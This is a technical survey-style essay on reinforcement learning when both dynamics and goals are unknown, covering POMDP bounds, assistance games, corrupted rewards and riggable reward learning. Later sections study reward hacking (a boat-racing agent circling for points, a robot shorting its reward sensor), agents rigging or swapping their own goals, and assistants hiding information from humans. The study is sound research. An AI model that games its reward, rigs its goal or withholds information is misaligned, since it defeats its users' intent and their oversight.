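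These results cover the number of attempts an agent needs. Computing time is a separate obstacle. Liu and colleagues cite a 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even when the agent knows the model. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, and computer scientists don't expect a fast general method for them. An agent that had learned both the dynamics and the reward function perfectly might therefore still be unable to compute the best policy.

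### Observations that reveal the state

The lock is hard because its good and bad states look the same. Liu and colleagues propose a condition that excludes this. For each step $h$, let the emission matrix $\mathbb{O}_h$ have one column per hidden state, listing the probability of each observation in that state. In the lock, the columns for the good and bad states are identical until the end. A POMDP is $\alpha$-weakly revealing if

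$$\min_h \sigma_S(\mathbb{O}_h) \ge \alpha > 0,$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the $S$-th largest singular value and $S$ is the number of states. If this number is positive, any two mixtures of states that have no state in common produce different distributions of observations. If it is close to zero, the difference may be very hard to detect.

A version of the tiger problem in which the agent hears a growl at every step illustrates $\alpha$. If growls come from the correct side with probability $p$, the matrix has $p$ on its diagonal and $1-p$ elsewhere, and its singular values are 1 and $|2p - 1|$. So $\alpha$, the smaller of the two, is 0.7 when hearing is 85 per cent accurate, 0.3 when it is 65 per cent accurate, and 0 when growls are pure noise.

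For weakly revealing problems, Liu and colleagues give an algorithm called optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, or OMLE. It repeats three steps:

1. Keep every model whose log-likelihood on the data so far is within a margin $\beta$ of the highest that any model achieves.
2. Among these models, find the one that promises the highest expected return, together with the policy that would earn it.
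3. Follow that policy for an episode and add the record to the data.

Optimism was used before OMLE. R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002 for problems with visible states, assumes that an action gives the maximum reward until the agent has tried it often enough to learn what it does. OMLE applies the same idea to whole models, and the agent follows the best policy for the model that predicts the highest reward. If that model is right, the policy is already the best one. If it predicts too much reward, the results fall short, and after enough such episodes the model drops out of the set. This works only if the agent can see the shortfall, which the optimistic agent in the corridor with the hidden coin values could not.

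The number of episodes OMLE needs grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ and is polynomial in $S$, $H$, $1/\alpha$, the number of actions $A$ and the number of observations $O$, so it is no longer exponential in $H$. Some dependence on $1/\alpha$ is unavoidable, because Liu and colleagues prove that on some problems any algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/(\alpha H)$ episodes, unless trying every action sequence takes fewer. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) puts a combination lock inside a revealing POMDP to study how the number of episodes must grow with $1/\alpha$ and $O$.

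When there are more states than observations, one observation can't separate all the states, but a sequence of $m$ observations may. OMLE then follows its optimistic policy for part of each episode and acts at random for the rest, to collect observations that help tell the hidden states apart. The bound on the number of episodes it needs now includes a power of $A^m$, where $A$ is the number of actions, and any algorithm needs on the order of $A^{m-1}$ episodes in the worst case. With six actions, $A^{m-1}$ is 6 for $m = 2$, 1,296 for $m = 5$ and about ten million for $m = 10$, at which point learning is again like finding a lock's combination by trial and error.

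These theorems assume that the reward is a known function of the observation. The agent's goal can still be unknown under this assumption. If the environment displays the reward, the display is part of the observation, and the agent can know in advance that its reward is whatever the display shows. It doesn't know which states lead to reward, but it learns that along with the rest of the model. The count of completed levels in ARC-AGI-3 is such a display. The assumption does rule out rewards that the agent never sees.

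*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) makes a similar assumption and studies agents that can choose to measure the state. If the reward depends only on the observed state, these problems are weakly revealing over two steps with $\alpha = 1$, so they too can be learned from a polynomial number of samples.

The last level of ARC Prize's sample game has 64 blocks, each of which can be present or absent, giving $2^{64}$ combinations, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. A guarantee that is polynomial in the number of states is useless there, because it allows for every combination behaving differently. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) extends the algorithm to an arbitrary class of candidate models, so that one model can describe what clicking does to any block. The reward function is again known. The margin $\beta$ now depends on the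 logarithm of the size of the class, so a million candidates need a margin only about twice as wide as a thousand do.

A small class isn't enough by itself, though. The lock has 60,466,176 candidate models, and the natural logarithm of that number is only 17.9. The theorem therefore also requires, roughly, that a model that has predicted the results of all earlier policies well can't keep making large errors about new ones. The lock violates this condition because, after a million failures, every remaining model has predicted all of them correctly, but the one the agent picks next is still almost certainly wrong.

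The theorem also assumes that the true model is in the class. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that in low-rank MDPs, a related family of problems, existing algorithms suffer an error that doesn't vanish with more data when the structure they assume holds only approximately. Such an error may be the more serious risk for a player who has to invent the state space from pictures.

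Some recent work doesn't divide learning into episodes, which suits an agent that can't restart at will. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, treat the last few actions and observations as the state and prove tight bounds on the data needed to estimate the resulting model from a single unbroken run.

### Learning the dynamics before the goal

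In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) treat the two unknowns, dynamics and reward, one after the other. The agent first explores a fully observed MDP without any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly designed by an adversary, and has to find a near-optimal policy without any more experience.

For each state $s$ and step $h$, the algorithm sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and uses an existing learning method to find policies that get there. It then runs these policies in random order, records the episodes and estimates the transition probabilities from them. Any standard planning method can then combine the estimated model with whatever reward function is supplied. The algorithm can ignore a state if no policy reaches it with more than a small probability, because a reward there would add very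 little to the expected return.

Ignoring logarithms and lower-order terms, the exploration phase needs at most on the order of $H^5 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about $S^2 A H^2/\epsilon^2$. If the agent has the reward function from the start, the figure is $S A H^2/\epsilon^2$. Preparing for any goal therefore requires $S$ times as many episodes in the worst case, or a thousand times as many with a thousand states. Roughly, this is because an agent with one goal needs only the average value of the next state for each action, which is a single number, while an agent that might receive any goal needs the probabilities of all $S$ possible next states.

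An agent in a dual-discovery problem does not need this extra experience if it sees rewards while it explores, because it has only one reward function to prepare for. Jin and colleagues remark that "learning the reward is typically not the statistical barrier" to efficient reinforcement learning. To learn where each action leads, the agent has to try it repeatedly in every state that matters, and by then it has also seen the action's reward. So if both states and rewards are visible, an agent that doesn't know the dynamics needs little additional experience to learn the reward function too. This argument doesn't cover agents that can't see the reward, and it assumes that it is practical for the agent to visit every state that matters.

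Visiting them all is expensive even under ideal conditions. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) considers an agent with a simulator, which can sample the result of any action in any state as often as it likes. With discount factor $\gamma$ and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the number of samples needed is

$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^3 \epsilon^2} \log \frac{S A}{\delta}\right),$$

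where $\Theta$ means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant. The cost grows almost in proportion to the number of state–action pairs, and without further assumptions no method can improve on that.

*Optimistic MLE* extends reward-free learning to problems with hidden states. A variant of its algorithm learns dynamics accurate enough to plan for all reward functions at once, provided the models satisfy a stronger version of the paper's condition. The reward here again depends only on what the agent observes.

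### Reward functions that change without notice

In the problems so far, the reward function is unknown but fixed. A latent MDP has $M$ candidate MDPs, each with its own dynamics and reward function. One is drawn at random at the start of each episode, and the agent sees states and rewards but not which candidate it is facing. In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) prove that with $S$ states and $A$ actions, learning an approximately optimal policy can take on the order of $(SA)^M$ episodes, even when every candidate is deterministic. With ten states and six actions, $(SA)^M$ is 3,600 for two candidates, 216,000 for three and about 778 million for five.

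Learning is hard because an episode may be too short to show which candidate produced it, so the agent can't sort its records by candidate. If episodes are long enough to try every action in every state several times, the agent can group similar episodes and learn each candidate separately. The number of episodes needed also becomes polynomial if the candidates differ enough and the agent finds out after each episode which one it faced.

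*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm for general latent MDPs that matches the lower bound. It needs $\mathrm{poly}(S, A)^M$ samples and assumes only that $M is a small constant and that episodes last more than $2M$ steps. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible models, looks for a policy for which they predict different results, and gathers data by running variations on that policy. It repeats this until no such policy remains.

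These bounds apply to methods such as VariBAD, which learn a prior from many unlabelled tasks. If the tasks are short and differ in arbitrary ways, the resources needed to learn that prior can grow exponentially with the number of kinds of task. The bounds don't apply to a player of a single ARC-AGI-3 game, because the game has one set of rules and presumably one kind of goal.

In a reward-mixing MDP, the candidates share the same dynamics and differ only in their reward functions. The agent can't learn such a problem from average rewards. Suppose there are two levers, and pulling either costs a small fee. In the first world, both levers pay in half of the episodes and neither pays in the other half. In the second world, exactly one lever pays in each episode, and it is equally likely to be either. Each lever pays half the time in both worlds. But after one lever pays, the agent should pull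 the other in the first world and not in the second. To find out which world it is in, the agent has to estimate how often both levers pay in the same episode.

*Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (2021) gives the first efficient algorithm for two reward functions, based on correlations of this kind. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to any number $M$ of reward functions by estimating correlations among up to $2M - 1$ rewards. The number of episodes it needs grows as $(SA)^{\min(2M-1,\,H)}/\epsilon^2$, multiplied by further factors that depend on $M$ and $H$. The paper's lower bound is far smaller, at $(SA)^{\Omega(\sqrt{M})}/\epsilon^2$, where $\Omega(\sqrt{M})$ means at least a constant times $\sqrt{M}$.

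The gap makes it hard to say how much easier learning is when only the reward function is hidden. It does seem to be easier, and the best hint comes from deterministic problems. If each reward function always gives the same reward for the same action, the exponent in the 2022 result falls from order $M$ to order $\log M$. When the dynamics vary too, the exponent in the 2021 lower bound remains $M$ even for deterministic candidates.

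The agent may never find out what the reward functions were. If it can't visit the same state twice in an episode, it can't measure some of the correlations that would identify them. Kwon and colleagues show that the agent doesn't need to know the reward functions, because any model that gives nearly the right probabilities for what the agent will see under every policy also yields a nearly optimal policy. With two reward functions, the number of episodes needed to recover the model grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ even for the best possible algorithm, whereas the number needed to act well grows only as $1/\epsilon^2$.

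### Two models that fit the same data

Dynamics can also be unidentifiable, however much data the agent has. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, using a system with three hidden states in a row. The agent can sense, reset or float. Sensing reports whether the system is in the left state. Resetting gives the same report and moves the system to the left state. Floating moves the system at random and reports nothing. None of these actions distinguishes the middle state from the right one.

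The proof starts from one set of probabilities for floating and transforms it with a matrix into another. Carrying out the transformation, and naming the states so that the two models look as similar as possible, gives these figures:

| Floating from … to … | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| left to left | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| left to middle | 0.5 | 0.526 |
| left to right | 0.1 | 0.074 |
| middle to left | 0.5 | 0.475 |
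| middle to middle | 0.1 | 0.126 |
| middle to right | 0.4 | 0.399 |
| right to left | 0 | 0 |
| right to middle | 0.5 | 0.526 |
| right to right | 0.5 | 0.474 |

Suppose the agent resets, floats some number of times and then senses. In both models, it finds the system in the left state with probability 0.4 after one float, 0.41 after two and 0.314 after three. Shaw and colleagues prove that, for every sequence of actions, the two models give every sequence of observations the same probability.

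Either model therefore works for any goal that depends only on observations, but not for one that depends on the hidden state. If success means reaching the right-hand state, a single float from the left succeeds with probability 0.1 under one model and 0.074 under the other, and no experiment with these actions can determine which is correct. The agent can learn only how the system moves between groups of states that look alike.

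A visible reward would help here. If the agent received a reward whenever it acted in the middle state, it could tell that state from the right-hand one, and data could then rule out one of the models. Rewards are therefore evidence about the dynamics as well as the goal. Liu and colleagues deliberately exclude this help from their 2022 theorems by assuming that the reward carries no information beyond the observation.

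The opposite question is when a model that fits the data well must also be close to the truth. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) answers it first for problems with at least as many observations as states. It assumes that different mixtures of states produce different distributions of observations, that no action turns two different mixtures into the same one, that the agent takes every action with some minimum probability whatever it observes, and that the agent keeps visiting all the states. Under these conditions, once the states are matched up (their labels are arbitrary), the error in the estimated dynamics has an upper limit that depends on how far the model's likelihood falls below the true model's.

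Zhang and colleagues extend the result to problems with more states than observations, and believe theirs is the first guarantee of full recovery from finite data for that case. The guarantee doesn't depend on the reward function, so an agent could reuse the recovered model for different goals. Most agents don't need full recovery, however. OMLE is guaranteed to behave well even though its model is not guaranteed to be the true one.

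### What a good prior changes

The lower bounds show that every algorithm does badly on some problem. It is as if someone set the lock's code after studying how the agent will search. Most codes aren't chosen that way. If the agent knows the code is one of 100 popular ones, all equally likely, it needs 50.5 attempts on average instead of 30 million. The Bayes-adaptive formulation can express this knowledge as a prior, but a bound that holds for every problem in a class can't account for it.

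Suppose an agent knows the dynamics perfectly, and the goal is one of 1,000 equally likely states. The agent tests a state by going there, and on average it needs $(1 + 2 + \dots + 1000)/1000 = 500.5$ tests to find the goal. If a clue narrows the candidates to ten, the average falls to 5.5, and if the clue identifies the goal, one test is enough. Even a clue that points to the right state only with probability 0.9 lowers the average to $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 501 = 51$ tests, if the other 999 states are equally likely when the clue is wrong. None of these averages holds if the prior gives the true goal zero probability.

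Clues are less useful to an agent that is unsure of the dynamics or the state. Suppose it sets out for a candidate state, sees no sign of success and is only 90 per cent sure that it arrived. The failure cuts the odds on that candidate by a factor of ten but doesn't eliminate it, so the agent may have to go back.

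## What can be learned when success is never shown directly

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game knows when a level is finished, but many agents get no such signal. For example, a cleaning robot can't directly observe whether the rooms are clean enough for the people who live there, and a sensor built for the purpose might give wrong readings. Such an agent needs other evidence about the reward parameter $\theta$, and the best-known proposals use the behaviour of a person who knows the goal.

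### A distribution over utility functions

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey described an agent that has no fixed reward function and instead holds a probability distribution over utility functions. A utility function $U$ gives a value to a complete history $h$, the whole record of the agent's actions and observations. After the history so far, $h_t$, the agent chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_t, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

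The agent considers every history that could follow from an action. *Value learners and wireheading*, a commentary on the proposal, explains that the agent weights each history by its probability and by the distribution over utility functions that would hold if that history occurred.

The commentary's example is a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.6 to the workplace being the right destination, a correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and phoning the owner subtracts 0.1. Flying straight to the workplace is worth 0.6. Phoning first is worth 0.9, so under the formula the agent has a reason to ask. The value is higher because every history that contains an answer leaves only one plausible utility function, and the drone can act on it.

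The formula doesn't specify $P(U \mid h)$. The designer has to supply a rule under which, for example, the word "home" on the phone counts as evidence that the owner wants a delivery to the home. If that rule is wrong, the drone can't correct it from experience, because it never sees a reward that contradicts its interpretation of its owner. It can correct wrong beliefs about the wind, because they will lead it off course and it can observe that. A designer who can't write down the reward function must therefore write down what counts as evidence about it, which may be just as hard.

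### A person who knows the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a game between a human and a robot who share one reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Both see the state and each other's actions, and both know the dynamics. The human also knows $\theta$, while the robot has only a prior over it. The robot's policy depends on past states and actions but not on rewards, so the human's actions are its only evidence about the goal. Dual discovery differs from this game in that the dynamics are also unknown.

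If the human follows a fixed policy $\pi^H$, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$. After it sees the human take action $a^H$, its belief becomes

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

Here the human's policy serves as the observation function. Just as the agent in the tiger problem had to know how often it would mishear, this robot has to know how likely the human is to take each action under each possible goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence on the entire human policy a distinctive feature of such games. The same action can be strong evidence of the human's goal or no evidence at all, depending on what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

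A person who knows that the robot is learning may also change her behaviour to teach it. To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an imaginary coordinator, who sees the state and all actions but not $\theta$. On each turn the coordinator does three things:

1. It gives the robot an action.
2. It gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible value of $\theta$.
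3. It watches what the human does and discards the values of $\theta$ for which the rule lists a different action.

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, where $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of $\theta$. There is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. The problem is much easier than the general one, in which two cooperating players each hold private information, because here the only private information is $\theta$, which never changes. But with ten values of $\theta$ and three actions for each player, the coordinator still chooses among $3^{10} \times 3 = 177{,}147$ instructions on every turn.

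In one worked example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, with every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A human who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item she prefers.

Suppose that $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and the robot sees them and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 pairs.

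So a robot that assumes its user is doing the task as well as possible should expect her to do otherwise. The benefit is small in this example, since the average total rises only from 69 to about 69.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot learned to navigate a grid from demonstrations. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator designed to teach visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 random reward functions, the teaching demonstrations led to better results on all three measures. The demonstrators were programs, so the simulation doesn't show that people teach this way.

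The reduction also assumes that the two players agree on their policies before the human learns $\theta$. If the robot took two paperclips to mean that she wanted staples, the average total would drop from 69 to 24, and the robot would never detect the mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players to follow an agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave the question of how the players could reach agreement to later work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of that question, using what is now the usual name for this family of problems. It studies a repeated game in which the human sees a hidden state each round and the assistant sees only her actions. It gives the first provably efficient algorithms with which the two can learn near-optimal policies separately.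 The guarantee assumes that the human follows her half of the method, which a real user may not do.

### Acting before the goal is clear

An agent could first learn the reward function and then act on it. Shah and colleagues (2020) compared this two-stage approach with assistance, in which the agent does both at once. Suppose a robot has to make either tea or coffee for someone who will be back in three minutes, and that boiling water takes three minutes. Both drinks need hot water, so a robot that waits to learn which one the person wants before it boils the water finishes three minutes later than one that starts right away. The robot that learns while it acts also doesn't need to ask about sugar if the person turns out to want neither drink. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) explains more generally that such an assistant can reduce its uncertainty where this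 matters for its decisions.

That paper's assistant also infers the person's biases along with her reward function, because behaviour reflects both. Someone who always takes the longer road home may like the view or may not know the shortcut, and her journeys would look the same. The usual compromise is to assume that people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. In the grid simulation, the robot did best when it modelled the person's choices as moderately noisy. It learned nothing when it modelled them as purely random, and when it modelled them as perfect, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

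People may also be unsure what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a simulated human chooses repeatedly among options while still learning how much she likes each. A robot that correctly modeled her learning improved the results of all four suboptimal learning methods tested. A robot that assumed she knew her preferences and made occasional mistakes could leave her worse off than having no robot. *Post mortem ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on this work, explains that the correct model is harder to use because the hidden variable is everything the human currently believes, given all she has seen, whereas in the 2016 game it is $\theta$, usually a short list of numbers.

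Evidence about goals can also come from what people have already done to their surroundings. Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, develops this idea as a way to reduce the need for expensive feedback. If a worn path goes around a flower bed, for example, the people who use the garden probably want the flowers left alone. To infer this, an agent has to know that walking wears paths, that crossing the bed would have been shorter, and that flowers don't survive being walked on. An agent that doesn't yet know the dynamics can't infer the goal from the scene, so here too each of the two unknowns in dual discovery makes the other harder to learn.

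*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to direct harm, so it avoids inferring one. Its assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions influence what happens next. Pursuing this goal doesn't require $\theta$, but it also doesn't reveal which of several open options she would like help with.

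### Reward signals that may be false

In a monitored MDP, an agent that can't see its reward gets a blank, so it can tell that the reward is missing. A wrong number is more dangerous because it gives no such signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this case with a true reward function $\dot R$ and a corruption function $C_s$ for each state $s$. The agent sees only $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$ but should maximise the total of $\dot R$. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, which really happened, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

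Two worlds, each with two rooms, are enough to show the difficulty. The robot's sensor is correct in world A but reverses every reward in world B.

| Room | Reward the robot sees | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot gets the same data in both worlds, no matter what it does or for how long. If it spends $k$ of 100 steps in the shower, it earns $k$ in world A and $100 - k$ in world B. Dividing its time equally guarantees 50, and no policy guarantees more. A robot that knew which world it was in would earn 100.

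Everitt and colleagues generalise this to any problem with rewards between 0 and 1. Every reward function $\dot R$ has a mirror image, $1 - \dot R$, and for every corruption function there is another that makes the agent observe the same rewards under the mirror image. Over $t$ steps, a policy's true rewards in these two worlds add up to $t$, so any policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Regret is the difference between what a policy earns and what the best policy for that world would have earned. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

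Everitt and colleagues say this result isn't surprising, because such broad assumptions leave no connection between observed and true rewards. Their next theorem is more troubling. It allows corruption in only two states, lets the agent reach any state and stay there, and makes high rewards common. A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true one can still have an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the regret is 0.9 out of a possible 1. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best under its prior, but in some world that fits the same observations, that state has the lowest true reward and another has the highest.

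Learning about a state from other states helps. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, which is where its sensor fails. Suppose instead that the robot receives reports about both rooms in each room, and knows that at most one room distorts them. If the reports in both rooms give the shower a reward of 0 and the kitchen a reward of 1, the robot can be certain that these are the true rewards, because any other reward function would mean that both rooms had distorted the reports. If it had seen only a 0 for the shower while in the shower and a 1 for the kitchen while in the kitchen, three of the four possible reward functions would still fit.

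Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time, provided it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With more than $2q$ observations, the correct ones are always the majority. If one state is corrupt, for example, observations from three states are enough.

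Human behaviour can provide such feedback, since a person who turns left at a fork gives evidence about what lies down both roads. Stories and a supervisor's occasional careful evaluations can provide it too. But the guarantee applies better to faulty sensors than to people who make mistakes. A short circuit in the shower stops when the robot leaves the room, whereas a supervisor who misjudges the shower may do so wherever the robot is. If every report is wrong in the same way, the agent again cannot distinguish between two worlds that produce identical data.

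### Goals that the agent can steer

Dewey's formula scores each future using the utility functions the agent would consider likely in that future. An action can therefore raise the expected score just by changing the agent's goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents that learn their values face this problem and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave a more general analysis of agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time.

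The running example is a child who asks one parent what career to choose and accepts the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child's reward function becomes $R_B$, which is easy to satisfy and gives 10. If it is "doctor", the reward function becomes $R_D$, which gives 1. Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father 1, so the child asks the mother. The child learns nothing by asking, and has in effect chosen a goal by choosing whom to ask.

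To state what went wrong, Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probabilities $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that it gives to each reward function after a complete history $h$. The agent also has a prior $\xi$ over environments $\mu$. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ that the agent could follow after any partial history $h_m$. Otherwise it is riggable. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a distribution $\eta$ over reward functions for each environment such that

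$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

In an uninfluenceable process, the environment determines the correct reward function, or at least how likely each one is, and the agent's actions only help it learn which environment it is in. The example with the parents can be of either type, depending on what the child believes about the parents' answers.

| What the child believes | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
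|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

If the parents' answers are independent, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't change them. But when the parents disagree, which career is right isn't determined until the child asks one of them.

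Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weaker converse also holds. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the reward functions in the uninfluenceable one can be strange. For example, when the parents answer independently, a world in which both say "banker" gets the reward function $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$.

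A game of chess shows how an unriggable process can still go wrong. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win instead. The probability that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

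A riggable process can lead an agent to a choice that is worse under every reward function. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 under either reward function. Asking the father then gives 10 instead of 9 for a banker, and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. The child still asks the mother, because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker after asking her with the 1 it would get as a doctor after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to make a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it is learning about. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces such a choice.

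They also trained simple agents on a small grid with money to the north (worth 10 to a banker), a stethoscope to the south (worth 1 to a doctor), and a parent on each side. Each step cost 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them, even though it could predict their answer. Its learning process counted only answers it had heard, so until it asked, it gave each career a probability of one half, and going straight to the money appeared to be worth 4.9. Under the reward function that either parent would have named, it was worth −0.1.

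The remedy is to learn what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed, harmless way. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour's time can write its own. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if it had never been switched on gains nothing by writing, since its own message is no evidence about that. Formally, one chooses a default policy $\pi$ and lets each environment determine the reward function that the original process would have learned under $\pi$:

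$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. On the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the correct goal. When the parents' answers were independent, the corrected agent walked further to ask her and earned 5.0 on average. The original agent asked the nearer father and estimated its reward at 5.2, but by the mother's standard it earned 2.45. The comparison partly assumes its conclusion, because the default policy also set the standard by which Armstrong and colleagues judged both agents. If the father had been the better guide, the remedy would have committed the agent to the wrong goal.

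Designers must therefore settle much in advance, including the default policy and exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a drawback because people often discover that a goal is wrong only after an agent has started to pursue it.

The robot in the 2016 game avoids these problems as long as its model is right. Its $\theta$ is fixed, so by Bayes' rule the average of the robot's possible future beliefs about $\theta$ equals its present belief, whatever it does. A robot with a correct model that pressed the human to ask for paperclips would treat her request as weak evidence. But if the robot wrongly took every request as sincere, it could choose its own goal by choosing how to press her, much as the child does by choosing a parent.

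### A person who also sees only part of the state

In the 2016 game, the robot cannot see the goal, but both players can see the state. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, give each player separate, partial observations. The coordinator's shortcut no longer keeps the problem small, because each player's private information grows with every observation. Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as problems known to need more than polynomial time.

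Hidden states also complicate a common argument for assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which develops a way to solve larger assistance games, argues that these games remove incentives for deception. But Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with exactly the same goal as the human may still have reason to keep information from her. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given her more information about the state. They find three reasons for an assistant to take such an action.

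An assistant may have seen something that the human hasn't, and blanking her screen may be its only way to tell her. If they both understand that a blank screen means "take the left door", blanking it passes on that message but hides whatever else the screen would have shown. This can be optimal even when the human also plays optimally. It is still consistent with the classic result that information never hurts a decision-maker, because there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with what the human observes, even if some of its actions would do so on their own.

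An assistant may also hide information to find out what the human wants. Suppose she cares only about price or only about speed, with equal probability. The train is usually faster and more expensive than the bus, but today it is both faster and cheaper. If the assistant shows her today's prices, she takes the train in either case and it learns nothing. If it hides them, she takes the train if she cares about speed and the bus if she cares about price. Half the time, then, she takes the bus and loses, say, 1 point. But if the assistant then has to book ten more journeys, each worth 1 point if it suits her, knowing her preference raises the expected total from 5 to 10. Emmons and colleagues prove that the incentive to hide information disappears if she plays optimally instead of taking the best immediate option, or if she can tell the assistant what she prefers.

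The remaining reason is human error. A common model has people choose an option with a probability proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is its value, so they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Suppose one option looks better by 4 points when some detail is hidden. With the detail visible, its lead is either 7 points or 1, with equal probability. The same option is best either way, so a perfect chooser has no use for the detail. Someone who follows the model picks the wrong option 1.8 per cent of the time without the detail and 13.5 per cent with it, and their average loss rises from about 0.07 to 0.14 points.

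Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can account for what it hides. Her beliefs about the state become less certain but stay calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. A human who takes what she sees at face value can form false beliefs. In the travel example, she wrongly believes that the train is more expensive today.

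## Simulation experiments on small problems

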